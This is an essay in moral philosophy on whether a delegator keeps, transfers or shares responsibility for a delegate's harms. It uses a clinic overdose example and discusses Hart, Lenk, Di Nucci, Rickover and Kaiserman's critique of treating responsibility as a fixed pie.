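# Can responsibility be delegated, or only shared?

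## The question and the meanings of responsibility

In delegation, a delegator gives another person or system, the delegate, a task and some discretion over how to do it, usually with a power to take the task back. Managers delegate to employees, officers to subordinates, homeowners to builders, and many people now delegate to machines. If the delegate causes harm, what happens to the delegator's responsibility? On the retention view, the delegator keeps it, because handing over control does not by itself hand over responsibility. Other people may also become responsible. On the transfer view, a role, an agreement or a command can move responsibility from one person to another. Some writers on autonomous machines think that responsibility can also lapse, leaving a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

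The dispute is hard to judge partly because "responsibility" has several meanings and people switch between them mid-argument. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits two philosophers of the 1960s, H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg, with showing how much legal and moral writing rested on that confusion. He also complains that many later writers continued to confuse the meanings.

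### One overdose, four questions

Ana runs a clinic and assigns night-time dosing to Ben. One night a patient receives 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg and is harmed. "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things here: whose duty the dose was, who must explain what happened, who deserves blame, and who must pay for the harm.

The first is about task responsibility, a forward-looking duty to see that something happens or does not happen. Ben had this duty from the start of his shift, and would have had it even if every patient had received the right dose. Ana very likely had a duty too, but hers was to see that the clinic gave doses safely, not to give them herself. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes responsibility-as-task, where the agent has to do the thing itself, from responsibility-as-obligation, which can consist of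 supervising whoever does it. So it may be correct to say both that the dose was Ben's duty and that it was Ana's.

The other questions concern the past. They usually presuppose outcome responsibility, the relation between an agent and something that happened because of what the agent did or failed to do. Answerability means that others can properly demand that the agent explain and justify what happened. Blameworthiness means deserving blame for what one did or failed to do, and liability means being required to pay, repair the damage or suffer a penalty.

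Different people can be responsible in these different senses. Suppose a supplier had packed 50 mg tablets in a box marked 5 mg, and nobody at the clinic could have told the difference. The dose was still Ben's duty, and the patient's family can still properly ask him and Ana what happened. But Ben and Ana have a good explanation, and whatever blame there is belongs to the supplier. The clinic's insurer may have to pay even though it did nothing. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether Ben was responsible.

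There is some evidence that people outside philosophy also distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility. In two experiments with 200 participants each, Lima and colleagues described bail decisions and asked how far humans and AI programs bore each of eight kinds of responsibility. Ratings of task, authority, power and obligation formed one cluster, and ratings of blame, praise, liability and causation formed another. This support is modest because participants rated single sentences about one kind of decision, and the wording of those sentences may partly explain the clusters.

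### Hart's drunken captain

Most of these distinctions go back to the legal philosopher Hart, who drew them with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson reprints in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He was rumoured to be insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He blamed the winter storms, but the courts found him legally responsible. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

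Hart sorted these uses into four senses. Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a place or office. Causal responsibility means having brought something about, so a storm can have it as well as a captain. Liability-responsibility, legal or moral, means being open to punishment, payment or blame. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, deliberate about it and control one's conduct accordingly.

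Task responsibility is close to Hart's role-responsibility, if "role" is read as loosely as Hart read it. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, recalls his example of two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Hart counts these as roles, so Ben can be responsible for the dosing through one night's arrangement, without a job title. Outcome responsibility is narrower than Hart's causal sense, because only agents can have it. Blameworthiness matches Hart's moral responsibility less closely, because by the time of the captain story Hart no longer equated moral responsibility with deserving blame. He held that a morally responsible person meets a certain range of the conditions for blame, mostly psychological ones, but may not meet the others. Johnson's own list suggests what the others might be. The person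 must have had the relevant capacities, done something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. In the case of the mislabelled box, Ben is not blameworthy because he does not meet the second condition.

Hart's scheme has no separate heading for having to explain oneself. Gardner adds one, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who thought that traditional accounts dwelt too much on blame when people often want to understand why someone acted. Gardner starts from what he calls basic responsibility, the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being, either by justifying what one did or by excusing it. He contrasts it with consequential responsibility, having to bear the adverse consequences that some norm attaches to wrongdoing, such as a duty to apologise or make repairs. A duty to explain is often the first of these consequences, because whether punishment follows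 can depend on how good the explanation is.

Gardner's contrast matters for delegation because he thinks the consequences can be transferred to someone else but the basic ability cannot. No law or contract can give that ability to someone who lacks it or remove it from someone who has it, and each person has it only for her own actions, including her contributions to what others do. Employers and parents, however, sometimes bear consequences for what other people did, and anyone can agree to bear them. Ana could promise to pay for Ben's mistakes, but no promise could make her the person whose reasons explain why Ben reached for that tablet.

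Answerability also has a direction. Lenk, in *What is Responsibility?*, analyses responsibility as a relation with up to six elements: someone is responsible for something, to somebody, before some judge or court, by some standard, within some area of action. Ben answers to Ana, Ana answers to the clinic's owners and perhaps to a regulator, and both Ben and Ana answer to the patient. When people say responsibility "stays with" a delegator, they are often talking only about upward answerability, such as Ana's to whoever put her in charge.

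The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues against dividing responsibility into many senses. He accepts that a duty is one thing and a cause another, but holds that responsibility for an outcome is a single relation with many possible consequences. His evidence is partly linguistic. "The table has four legs and five columns" sounds like a bad joke because "table" changes meaning halfway through. By contrast, it sounds normal to say that a woman's responsibility for an injury makes her a fit target of blame and also obliges her to apologise, compensate the victim and explain herself. Kaiserman treats this test as defeasible, and it hardly settles the matter alone. But his view can accommodate everything in the clinic case, since the relation may need one set of further conditions to ground blame and another to ground payment. It is also consistent with Gardner's point that people could transfer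 the consequences by agreement without transferring the relation that usually produces them.

### What counts as delegating

Ana delegated because she left some decisions to Ben, such as whom to see first or whether to wake a sleeping patient. She kept some control, meaning the ability to steer what happens, directly or through someone or something else. *Mission Command* (2019), the Department of the Army's manual on command and control, similarly describes delegation as allowing subordinates to decide and act for their commander in specified areas. The department's *Army Command Policy* (2026) sets more formal rules for the senior commander of a base. The commander must delegate in writing, list what is being delegated and give the date on which the delegation ends, and may not delegate some powers, such as convening a general court-martial.

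An exact instruction leaves little or nothing to decide. If Ana had told Ben to give the patient in bed four one 5 mg tablet at ten o'clock, he would have been carrying out her decision. Similarly, Boxer reports that Hart thought a soldier ordered to present arms, or to pick up one piece of litter, has a duty but not what anyone would call "a responsibility". Hart kept that word for fairly complex duties that demand care over time, and admitted that he was not sure where to draw the line. The difference is surely one of degree. The US Army's field regulations of 1905, which the Department quotes in its manual, advised officers who could not foresee the circumstances to stress the objective and leave the means open. Even an exact instruction can leave something to decide. If Ana had misspoken and said "50", anyone trained to give the drug might have stopped to ask.

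Resigning differs from delegating because Ana would give up the post itself. She could no longer take the dosing back, and her duty to oversee it would end, but she would keep outcome responsibility for what she had already done. If she left an unmarked bottle on the drug trolley on her last afternoon and someone used it a week later, the outcome would still be her doing.

A superior can also end a person's duties by relieving her of them, even under rules that seem to make responsibility permanent. The rule for US Navy commanding officers in the 2002 Code of Federal Regulations (*Title 32 CFR*) makes the officer's responsibility for the command "absolute", and delegating the execution of details "shall in no way relieve" the officer of it. But the rule makes an exception for officers whom competent authority has relieved. Responsibility for a command can therefore end, but the officer can't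 end it by delegating work.

Someone who abandons a task does not delegate it to anyone. If Ana goes home without arranging cover, and Ben notices and starts giving the doses himself, she has lost control of the dosing without delegating it. Her duty is unchanged, and she is now in breach of it.

### Two ways of sharing

"Sharing responsibility" can mean dividing it into portions or holding the same responsibility together. Flatmates share rent in the first sense and an address in the second. When a third person moves in, each of them pays less rent, but they all have the same address.

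Compensation is usually divided among the people who owe it. If the patient has lost $30,000, the payments from Ana and Ben should add up to $30,000, and the more one pays, the less the other owes. The duty to explain doesn't seem to be divided in this way. Ana has to say why she chose Ben and how she checked on him, but this doesn't reduce what Ben has to say about the tablet. Whether blameworthiness and outcome responsibility can be divided is contested, and Kaiserman, for example, denies that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Joint responsibility is the neutral term for responsibility that several people bear for the same thing, whether or not each bears less because of the others. Lenk holds that people can pass on some of the responsibilities of a role but cannot delegate or divide moral responsibility, though many can bear it together with no reduction for any of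 them. Part of his view is true by definition, however, and a defender of the transfer view need not accept the definition.

*Army Command Policy* describes both kinds of sharing within a few lines. Commanders "subdivide responsibility and authority" and assign portions of both to subordinates, but they keep overall responsibility for what their commands do. The passage makes better sense if commanders are dividing the work, so that each subordinate becomes responsible for one part of it while the commander remains responsible for all of it. If they were instead dividing a fixed quantity of responsibility, a commander who gave some away could not still have the whole.

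The claim that responsibility can only be shared is ambiguous. If Ana and Ben share responsibility as flatmates share rent, Ana has transferred part of hers to Ben. The retention view, on which a person who delegates keeps all her responsibility, therefore requires another kind of sharing, in which Ben becomes responsible without Ana becoming any less so.

### Why the slogans conflict

Officers often say that one can delegate authority but not responsibility. Many managers say that one can delegate responsibility but not accountability. Taken literally, the two slogans cannot both be true. The charts companies use to allocate work follow the second, marking whoever does a job as "responsible" and one person, often someone more senior, as "accountable" for it.

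They look much less opposed once each is applied to the clinic.

| In the clinic | In the officers' slogan | In the managers' slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gives the doses and decides how | Authority, which Ana can delegate | Responsibility, which Ana can delegate |
| Ana must see that dosing is safe, and answer to those above her | Responsibility, which Ana keeps | Accountability, which Ana keeps |
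| Ana or Ben deserves blame for the overdose | No separate word | No separate word |

On this reading, both slogans mean that Ana can give Ben a task responsibility and the power to decide how to meet it, but she keeps her own task responsibility to oversee the work and stays answerable for how it goes.

Officers and managers also use each other's vocabulary. *Army Command Policy*, in force since 15 April 2026, says that commanders retain "responsibility", but its provision on written delegations refers to the "responsibilities delegated". *Mission Command* says, under the heading "Responsibility", that commanders retain "overall accountability". *Commandership*, a Small Wars Journal article on Army command, uses the managers' wording, that a commander cannot delegate accountability. A Hodder Education magazine article for business students presents the officers' wording as the standard theory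 of management. Government ministers have used the same two words to draw another distinction.

The agreement is narrower than it might seem. Neither slogan bears on the third row of the table, so someone could accept both and still think that Ana deserves no blame, since she chose and supervised Ben well. The source of the retained answerability also matters. An army can make its commanders answer for everything that happens under them by adopting a rule, much as an insurer can make itself liable for storm damage by signing a policy. The rule is good evidence of what a commander owes the army, but much weaker evidence that a delegator keeps her responsibility where nobody has adopted such a rule, which is what defenders of the retention view have to show.

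## The view that control can be handed over but responsibility cannot

A defence of the retention view that does not depend on an army's rules has to start from the act of delegating. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that someone who hands over control, as Ana does when she gives Ben the night-time dosing, usually ends up with more of it.

### The control paradox

People use software and robots to improve their control over a task, then worry that the machines are taking control away from them. Di Nucci (2020) named his book *The Control Paradox* after this pattern. In one week in 2018, people had two reasons to worry: reports that social media had hugely influenced the 2016 US presidential election, and the first recorded death from a self-driving car.

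Di Nucci had already argued in a 2016 guest post about military drones, GAEI's *Are drones out of control?*, that people are biased towards control that is direct and conscious, so when they see an aircraft with no pilot they assume that someone has lost control of it. He replied that delegating control, whether to a person or a system, normally increases it rather than reducing it. His example was his bicycle, locked in the courtyard while he wrote. He was not watching it or even thinking about it, yet he had more control over it than if he had stood guard all day, because the lock did the job better than he could. He also drew on Cass Sunstein's idea of "choosing not to choose". People often let a friend or an expert decide for them, and may pay well for it, but they are still making a choice. Di Nucci thinks that delegating control is, in the same way, still a form of control.

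The lock, however, is a convenient example because it has no discretion and its owner keeps the key, whereas Ben makes decisions. Ana cannot be awake every night, so employing him gives her control she would otherwise lack over whether patients get their doses at 3 a.m., though she has less say over any particular dose than if she measured it herself. Di Nucci's claim is convincing about whether the job gets done, but less so about how. It also depends, as he concedes with "normally", on the delegate being better placed to do the job. An earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014), makes the similarly cautious argument that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, but that someone still has to work out how far people can sustainably delegate to them.

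In the book, Di Nucci applies the paradox to elections. Citizens give power to representatives to be governed better, then feel disempowered because they have no direct say. He thinks this may be one cause of populism, and that a better understanding of delegation might help. The comparison is limited because a single voter, unlike Ana, who can take the dosing back tomorrow, cannot take power back from a legislator mid-term, and many citizens voted for someone else. A voter who feels that she has lost control may therefore be judging her position more accurately than a cyclist who worries about his lock.

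In the GAEI post, Di Nucci treated a proper understanding of delegated control as a preliminary to questions about responsibility, not an answer to them. He objected to American drone strikes because of what the government chose to do with its control, not because it had lost control. By the US government's figures, the strikes it counted between 2009 and 2015 killed between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Other estimates put the civilian deaths as high as 800. He thought many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones, which made targeted killing politically easier.

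Di Nucci titled the last chapter of his book "Delegating Responsibility?". In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) uses Di Nucci's account of delegation to answer this further question, tracing responsibility for what a machine does back to the people who decided to delegate to it.

### What Lenk thinks can move

Lenk (1998) gives a more direct answer in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*. One of the paper's "working hypotheses" about responsibility inside organisations is that people can delegate tasks and powers together with the responsibilities that accompany them, but the delegator's responsibility "does not (necessarily) end there", and moral responsibility, in general, cannot be delegated.

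In the first part, Lenk concedes a good deal to the transfer view. If Ana assigns the dosing to Ben, then on Lenk's account a task responsibility passes to him, and the bracketed "necessarily" allows for cases where Ana's own task responsibility ends. Only moral responsibility stays with Ana, and Lenk qualifies even that with "in general".

Lenk ties moral responsibility to a person's own actions and the actions open to her, whereas task responsibility comes from a position. He illustrates this with the Challenger disaster of 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that rubber seals might break in the cold. Robert Lund, deputy director of the engineering department, supported them until a superior, Jerry Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then consented to the launch. NASA's project leader approved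 it without mentioning any doubts, and the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after take-off, killing seven astronauts. Mason's instruction may have changed Lund's role that evening, but Lund knew as much about the seals as before and could still have refused his consent.

Lenk also holds that moral responsibility is "not really divisible" but can be shared. People can bear it alone or jointly, "each person fully or partly". Because it allows for partial responsibility, this claim is weaker than the one in *What is Responsibility?*, where sharing reduces nobody's responsibility. In the 1998 paper, one person can be more responsible than another, though Lenk prefers comparing people to assigning percentages. One could say that Mason was more responsible than Lund, but not that he was 60 per cent responsible.

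Lenk illustrates the danger of dividing responsibility with a story about a village of wine-growers who agreed to thank their vicar with a barrel of wine, each pouring in two litres of his best. The vicar's first glass was pure water, because every grower had counted on the others to bring wine. Lenk rejects the similar reasoning that each member of a committee has less responsibility the more members it has. He insists that moral responsibility should not vanish as the numbers grow.

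But he also says that responsibility grows with power, influence and knowledge, and that people should not be held responsible for an outcome they could not have influenced. These two principles conflict when someone delegates. Ana passes some influence to Ben, which suggests that her responsibility shrinks, but the wine-growers' story is a warning against letting it shrink towards nothing. Lenk admits that "there is still much work to be done" to combine them.

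### Rickover's single individual

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who for 34 years ran the organisation that developed the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, held that nobody can reduce their responsibility by sharing or delegating it. In *Caught in the Leadership Paradox*, Cantonwine (2014), who compiled a volume of Rickover's writings, says his best-known statement on the subject comes from testimony to Congress in 1961. Rickover said that responsibility "may only reside and inhere in a single individual". He argued that a person who shares it keeps a "portion" as large as before, that a person who delegates it still has it, and that nobody can shift it to someone else through evasion, ignorance or passing the blame. He ended by saying that unless you can point to the man who is responsible when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible.

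INL's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the national laboratory in Idaho where the navy trained its reactor crews, prints nearly the same words and describes the thinking behind them. A submarine's crew could not escape a reactor accident, so the navy had to prevent accidents, and it relied above all on competent people to do so, whereas the civilian Atomic Energy Commission relied partly on building its test reactors far from people. Assuming that somebody else would catch a mistake was dangerous for an engineer in a submarine programme. Rickover's statement is therefore partly practical advice on how to behave before anything goes wrong.

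It also seems to contradict itself. The opening claim, that responsibility can be in only one individual, rules out sharing if it means that each outcome has exactly one responsible person. That reading would also clash with how Rickover ran his organisation. Cantonwine reports that Rickover's mantra was "I am personally responsible" and that he wanted everyone who worked there to be able to say it.

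A better reading is that responsibility always belongs to individuals and never to a group as such. Ana and Ben are both responsible for the overdose, and each has their own responsibility, much as two witnesses to an accident each have their own memory of it. "Share" then just means that other people are responsible too. "Portion" is an unfortunate word because it suggests a slice, but Rickover means that the portion does not get smaller.

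The last sentence of the statement suggests that he also worried about finding the responsible person. At a conference transcribed in *DASA 2019-2*, a speaker named De Boer cited Rickover on eleven cases that came before a Senate subcommittee. After days of digging, nobody had found out who made the decisions, because officials claimed secrecy and hid behind one another. The natural remedy is to name someone in advance for each decision. This ensures that at least one person can be identified as responsible, but it does not show that nobody else is.

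On this reading, Rickover disagrees with Lenk, who thinks a corporation can bear moral responsibility beyond that of its members. The retention view is compatible with either position. The more serious problem is that Rickover asserts the retention view without arguing for it. His statement covers responsibility that is "rightfully yours", and the ways of escape he lists are all things a person might try alone. Someone who holds the transfer view can agree that Ana cannot get rid of her responsibility by ignoring it or blaming Ben, but still think she could do so through an agreement he knowingly accepts.

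### The argument in steps

An argument that meets this opponent can be built from the materials above:

1. Delegating a task is itself an exercise of control.
2. A person is responsible for the foreseeable results of exercising control.
3. No later agreement changes what a person has done.
4. So a delegator remains responsible for the foreseeable results of delegating, whatever anyone agrees afterwards.

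"Responsible" here refers to outcome responsibility. The argument does not try to show that the delegator deserves blame.

**Step 1** relies on a weaker claim than Di Nucci's thesis. Delegating can be an exercise of control even when it leaves the delegator with less control than she had. If Ana gave the dosing to someone who was plainly drunk, she would have very little control over the doses that night, but only because of something she did while she still had control.

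*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a possible objection. It contends that delegating a function implies some form of acceptance by the recipient, so someone who switches on an AI system, which cannot refuse, has activated it rather than delegated to it. Even if that is the right way to use "delegate", the step still holds in a slightly different form. Pressing a button is also an exercise of control, and arguably a plainer one than assigning a nurse, because nobody else has to agree first.

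A harder objection concerns people who never really chose to hand anything over. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes three kinds of "imperfect delegation": people may accept an automated system because someone else induces them to, they may accept it in ignorance, or responsibility for using it may be spread over many people. An employer who requires staff to use a program both induces their acceptance and spreads the responsibility. A clerk there passes decisions to the program every day without having decided that a program should make them. The paper also argues that someone can lack meaningful control over an app even if it does what is in her ultimate interest. If so, the fact that the lock does a better job doesn't by itself show that its user has more control.

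The paper does not conclude that such people have no responsibility, and that conclusion doesn't follow from step 1. The step applies fully to the employer who chose the program. How far it applies to the clerk depends on what she knew and whether she could have refused. The same goes for voters, who each exercise very little control.

Step 2 is too broad. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives for thirty years can foresee that some customer will eventually hurt somebody with one. He exercised control in selling the knife, but few people would hold him responsible for the stabbing. Ana's position is different because Ben is doing a task that she had to see done, with access to drugs that she gave him. A defender could therefore restrict the step to what happens when a delegate carries out the delegator's task. This excludes the shopkeeper, but it makes the argument depend partly on what Ana's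 job was, not only on what she did, and the transfer view says that an agreement can change what her job is.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how it is described. Ana could not have predicted that Ben would misread this label on this night, but anyone who runs a clinic can predict that tired staff will sometimes misread labels. Almost no delegated failure is foreseeable when described that narrowly, and almost all are if the description is broad enough. A sensible test is whether the harm is of the kind that makes the task risky, as a tenfold overdose is. If Ben had poisoned a patient over a private grudge, with nothing in his past to warn Ana, step 2 would give no reason to hold her responsible. Whether she has anything to answer for when the harm was foreseeable but she took every reasonable care is a separate dispute.

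There is also the matter of how much responsibility she has. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on designing AI systems, adopts a rule from earlier work on people and machines. An agent's ability to control something should be at least as great as its authority to control it, and its authority at least as great as its responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The paper concludes that agents who exert more control carry more responsibility. Ben, who is holding the tablet, has more control over this dose than Ana does, so she would seem to carry less responsibility for it.

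The rule is about how people ought to design a system, however, and breaking it need not reduce anyone's responsibility. If Ana has too little control over what she is responsible for, she may be able to get more, as Rickover did. Cantonwine describes how Rickover made people throughout his organisation write weekly letters about the problems in their areas and send him the pink carbon copies, so that he could hear of trouble before it came up through the hierarchy. Because he read them, his claim that his responsibility was undiminished is easier to accept than the same claim from a manager who had arranged not to know about problems.

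Di Nucci's thesis has the odd consequence that, if delegating increases control and responsibility increases with control, Ana becomes more responsible by delegating. This makes some sense, because with ten nurses under her she can affect hundreds of doses that she could never have given herself, and she is responsible for the foreseeable results of how she organises the nurses. She may be responsible for more outcomes but less responsible for each one than the nurse who gave the dose.

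Step 3 looks the safest, since nobody can change the past. Even if the patient forgives Ana and the insurer agrees to pay, she still put Ben on nights.

But the step covers only later agreements, and most agreements about delegated work are made beforehand. *The Start Button Problem* maintains that in ordinary delegation, power over a task always brings responsibility for carrying it out, so the delegate becomes responsible for accomplishing it or failing to. Lenk could accept that, because he too lets task responsibilities move. But the transfer matters a great deal when the harm comes from an omission. Suppose Ben forgets a dose altogether. Ana did not give it either, but neither did the clinic's accountant, who did not fail to give it because it was never the accountant's task. Whether Ana failed to give it depends on whether it was still her task, and she and Ben may have settled that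 before the shift began.

Step 3 therefore gives better support for holding a delegator responsible for what she did than for what she failed to do. A defender can reply that Ana kept a duty to oversee Ben, so if she never checked his charts, that was her own omission. This is often true, but the three steps do not establish a duty of oversight, and an opponent will ask why an agreement could not transfer that duty too.

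### How strong a conclusion?

"You can't delegate responsibility" may express any of three claims about a delegator who was responsible to begin with.

| Claim | What it means for Ana | What it needs beyond the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Undiminished | She is as responsible as if she had given the dose herself | Neither Ben's involvement nor her weaker control over the dose makes her less responsible |
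| Reduced but never gone | She is less responsible than if she had given the dose herself, but always responsible to some extent | Responsibility comes in degrees, delegating lowers it, and nothing can lower it to zero |
| Not removed by delegating alone | Handing over the task is never enough by itself to end her responsibility | Nothing, if the claim covers only foreseeable results of what she did |

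The steps show that Ana is responsible for a result of putting Ben on nights, but not that she is as responsible as she would have been had she given the dose herself. They therefore do not establish Rickover's view that the delegator's responsibility is undiminished. Kaiserman argues, against what he calls the "pie fallacy", that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out. This would help Rickover but would not be enough, because even if Ben's responsibility did not reduce Ana's, hers might be smaller because she had less control over the dose.

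Lenk comes closer to saying that responsibility is reduced but never gone, since he allows that people can bear moral responsibility "partly" and denies that it vanishes in a crowd. Ordinary judgement probably supports the claim that it is reduced, but "never" goes too far. The steps gave no reason to hold Ana responsible for the poisoning she could not have foreseen. Lenk himself also holds that nobody without influence is responsible, so someone whose superior removed her from the post before she could affect anything would no longer be responsible.

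The steps do support the claim that delegating alone never removes responsibility, at least for the foreseeable results of what the delegator did. If Ana knew that Ben had already worked two shifts without sleep, she cannot clear herself of the overdose by pointing to his name on the roster, because she put it there. Many defenders of the transfer view could accept this modest claim. They can say that responsibility moves because of something more than the handover, such as an office that comes with its own duties, an agreement that makes the duty wholly Ben's, or an order that Ana had no right to refuse.

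## Whether there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide

If every harm came with a fixed amount of responsibility, any responsibility Ben had for the overdose would reduce Ana's. Kaiserman and other philosophers have argued that there is no fixed amount, and their case is strong. Their examples also show how Ana could be less responsible without any of her responsibility passing to Ben.

### The bucket and the pie

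In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick argued that responsibility is not "a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". He was discussing people who persuade others to commit crimes. Some hold that the persuader is not responsible for the crime, because the other person could have refused. Nozick suspected they were assuming that each act carries a fixed amount of responsibility, which might be measured by the punishment for it. On this model, the person who commits the crime can receive the whole punishment, which leaves no responsibility for the persuader. Nozick replied that when two people murder a third together, each may get the same sentence as a lone murderer, rather than half of it.

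This argument relies on punishment, which is a form of liability. A legislature could halve the sentences of people who kill in pairs without changing what any of them had done. The example works because halving the sentences would seem unjust, which suggests that each murderer is as responsible as a lone one. Nozick also claimed only to have knocked away "a major prop" of the view that persuaders should go unpunished. He left open how far someone else's decision can end a persuader's responsibility for the result.

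In a 1985 article, "Sharing Responsibility", the philosopher Michael Zimmerman similarly objected to treating responsibility as a pie. When people talk of sharing responsibility, they seem to imply that each additional person leaves a smaller slice for the rest, and Zimmerman denied that this ever happens. Kaiserman, who took the name "pie fallacy" from this image, finds the mistake in many places, including a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients who feel excessive guilt about an event divide a pie chart among everyone who played a part in it, and see their own slice shrink. Kaiserman doesn't dispute that this may make them feel better.

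He replaces it with a principle he calls individualism, which holds that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends entirely on facts about her, the outcome and the relations between them. The relevant relations are how much her action contributed to the outcome, how freely she acted, and whether she could have foreseen an outcome of that kind. Other people can cause these facts. If someone secretly drugs a man, who then lashes out and injures a bystander, the man is not responsible for the injury because he had no control over what he did. Nor would he have been responsible if an illness had caused the outburst.

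### Two assassins and a hardy victim

Kaiserman tests the idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide with three shooting cases. In *One Assassin*, A shoots V, who dies. In *Two Assassins*, A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In *Hardy Victim*, A and B again shoot at the same moment, but V is so tough that, unknown to either of them, it takes both bullets to kill him.

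A seems exactly as responsible in *Two Assassins* as in *One Assassin*. In both cases he fired the same shot for the same reasons, and it was enough to kill. If there were a fixed amount of responsibility for V's death, B's involvement would have to reduce A's share. It doesn't, and each of them is fully responsible for the death.

In *Hardy Victim*, however, Kaiserman thinks A is less responsible, because his shot only contributed to the death. This reduction doesn't require any of A's responsibility to pass to B. Suppose that B was never there, and that the second bullet came from a gun that fell off a shelf and fired. A's shot would still only have contributed to the death, and he would be responsible to the same reduced degree, even though nobody else would be responsible.

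Zimmerman disagreed about *Hardy Victim*. Every successful shot depends on other conditions, such as nothing standing in the bullet's way and the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he saw no reason to treat a second bullet differently. Kaiserman replies that people who assign responsibility treat some facts as background and others as causes. The background is usually whatever is normal, meaning typical, permitted or working as designed, so it includes the clear air between a gun and its target but not a second gunman. This seems right about the shooting, though it means, as Kaiserman accepts, that how much someone counts as having caused depends partly on what one expects of everybody else. Two people who know all the facts of a road accident can still disagree about whether the motorist's speed or the pedestrian's inattention caused it, because they treat different facts as background.

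### The relit bomb

In the assassin cases A and B act side by side, whereas a delegate acts after the delegator. Kaiserman also has cases in which people act in sequence. In one, A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, and the bomb kills V. In another, the fuse fizzles out, and a stranger who also hates V happens to pass by and relights it. A seems much less responsible for the death in the second case, although V would not have died without A's bomb. One might conclude that the stranger has relieved A of some of his responsibility.

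But suppose instead that lightning relights the fuse. A's responsibility seems reduced here too, even though lightning cannot be responsible for anything. So whatever reduces A's responsibility must be something the stranger and the lightning have in common.

Zimmerman tentatively suggested that other people's actions are often hard to foresee. Kaiserman objects that V's death was just as foreseeable in all three versions, since A planted the bomb to kill V. Only the way it happened was a surprise, and a murderer who misunderstands how his gun works is no less responsible for the killing. Kaiserman's own explanation is that lighting the fuse was enough to kill V in the original case but not in the other two, because in those the fuse went out.

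Other people's actions do not always have this effect. Suppose a reckless driver frightens a passenger into jumping out of the car, and the passenger breaks a leg. The driver may be fully responsible for the injury because the passenger had no reasonable alternative. Jumping counts as a normal response to the danger, so the reckless driving was enough to cause the injury.

### What Ben's choice changes

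Ana put Ben on nights, but the patient was harmed only because Ben then picked up the wrong tablet. If giving him the shift was not enough to cause the overdose, Ana contributed to the harm without fully causing it, and she is less responsible than if she had given the dose herself.

To check whether the difference went to Ben, one can replace him with something that can't be responsible. Imagine that Ana had installed a reliable dispensing machine, and that one night it jammed and released ten tablets instead of one. Her decision would have contributed about as much to the overdose as it did when she relied on Ben, and she would be responsible to about the same degree. So if she is less responsible when Ben makes the mistake, this is not because he is responsible. Nothing has passed from her to him. (Whether anyone is responsible for what more autonomous machines do is a separate dispute.)

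So the claim that responsibility cannot be divided does not prove that the delegator's responsibility is undiminished. Rickover conflates the two. Ana also can't argue that Ben's full responsibility leaves none for her, because in *Two Assassins* both men are fully responsible.

The same handover can reduce Ana's responsibility by a little or a lot, depending on how normal Ben's mistake was. If she gave him sixty patients and nobody to help, a misread label is to be expected, and her decision was almost enough to cause the harm by itself. If he read the label correctly and gave the tablet anyway to save himself a walk to the cupboard, his choice contributed much more to the harm.

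A defender of the transfer view can accept all this, because agreements affect what people may properly expect of one another. If Ben promised to check every label twice, his failure to do so is less normal than it would have been without the promise, which makes Ana's contribution smaller. The agreement has reduced her responsibility by changing her relation to the outcome, even though no responsibility passed from her to Ben. Individualism rules out a literal transfer of outcome responsibility, but many people who talk about transfer may need only this indirect effect.

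They can also point out that managers do, in an ordinary sense, hand out responsibility. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, imagines a teacher deciding where to seat two seven-year-olds, Billy and Bobby. Whichever boy sits next to Jack will become his best friend, and thirteen years later Jack will talk him into a serious assault. The teacher determines which boy will be responsible for an assault, but never had that responsibility to give away. Ana's roster similarly helps determine whether Ben or a colleague will be responsible for a given night's mistakes. Tadros argues that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person in itself, apart from any punishment or criticism. If so, Ana has a reason to divide the most dangerous shifts fairly among her nurses.

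Kaiserman uses the same reasoning against the idea that responsibility can shift to whoever forced the choice. Suppose A wants V dead and sends a trolley towards ten people, knowing that B will save them by diverting it towards V. Some philosophers say B's responsibility for V's death shifts to A. But B would have had the same reasons for the same choice if the trolley had run away by accident, and then there would have been nobody for his responsibility to shift to. Kaiserman concludes that B is responsible for the death in both cases, though B may deserve praise for it. The case would be different if A had hypnotised B, because B would not have been acting for reasons.

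### Does a smaller contribution mean less responsibility?

Rickover's defenders could still deny that a person who contributes less is less responsible. The opposing principle is that an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much she actually contributed to causing it. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017), calls this Proportionality and finds it highly plausible. Someone who lifts a heavy dictionary onto a shelf alone causes all of the lifting, but if a friend helps, each of them causes part of it. Proportionality links each person's responsibility to her own contribution without requiring the contributions to add up to any particular total, so it needn't treat responsibility as a pie, though it can sound that way.

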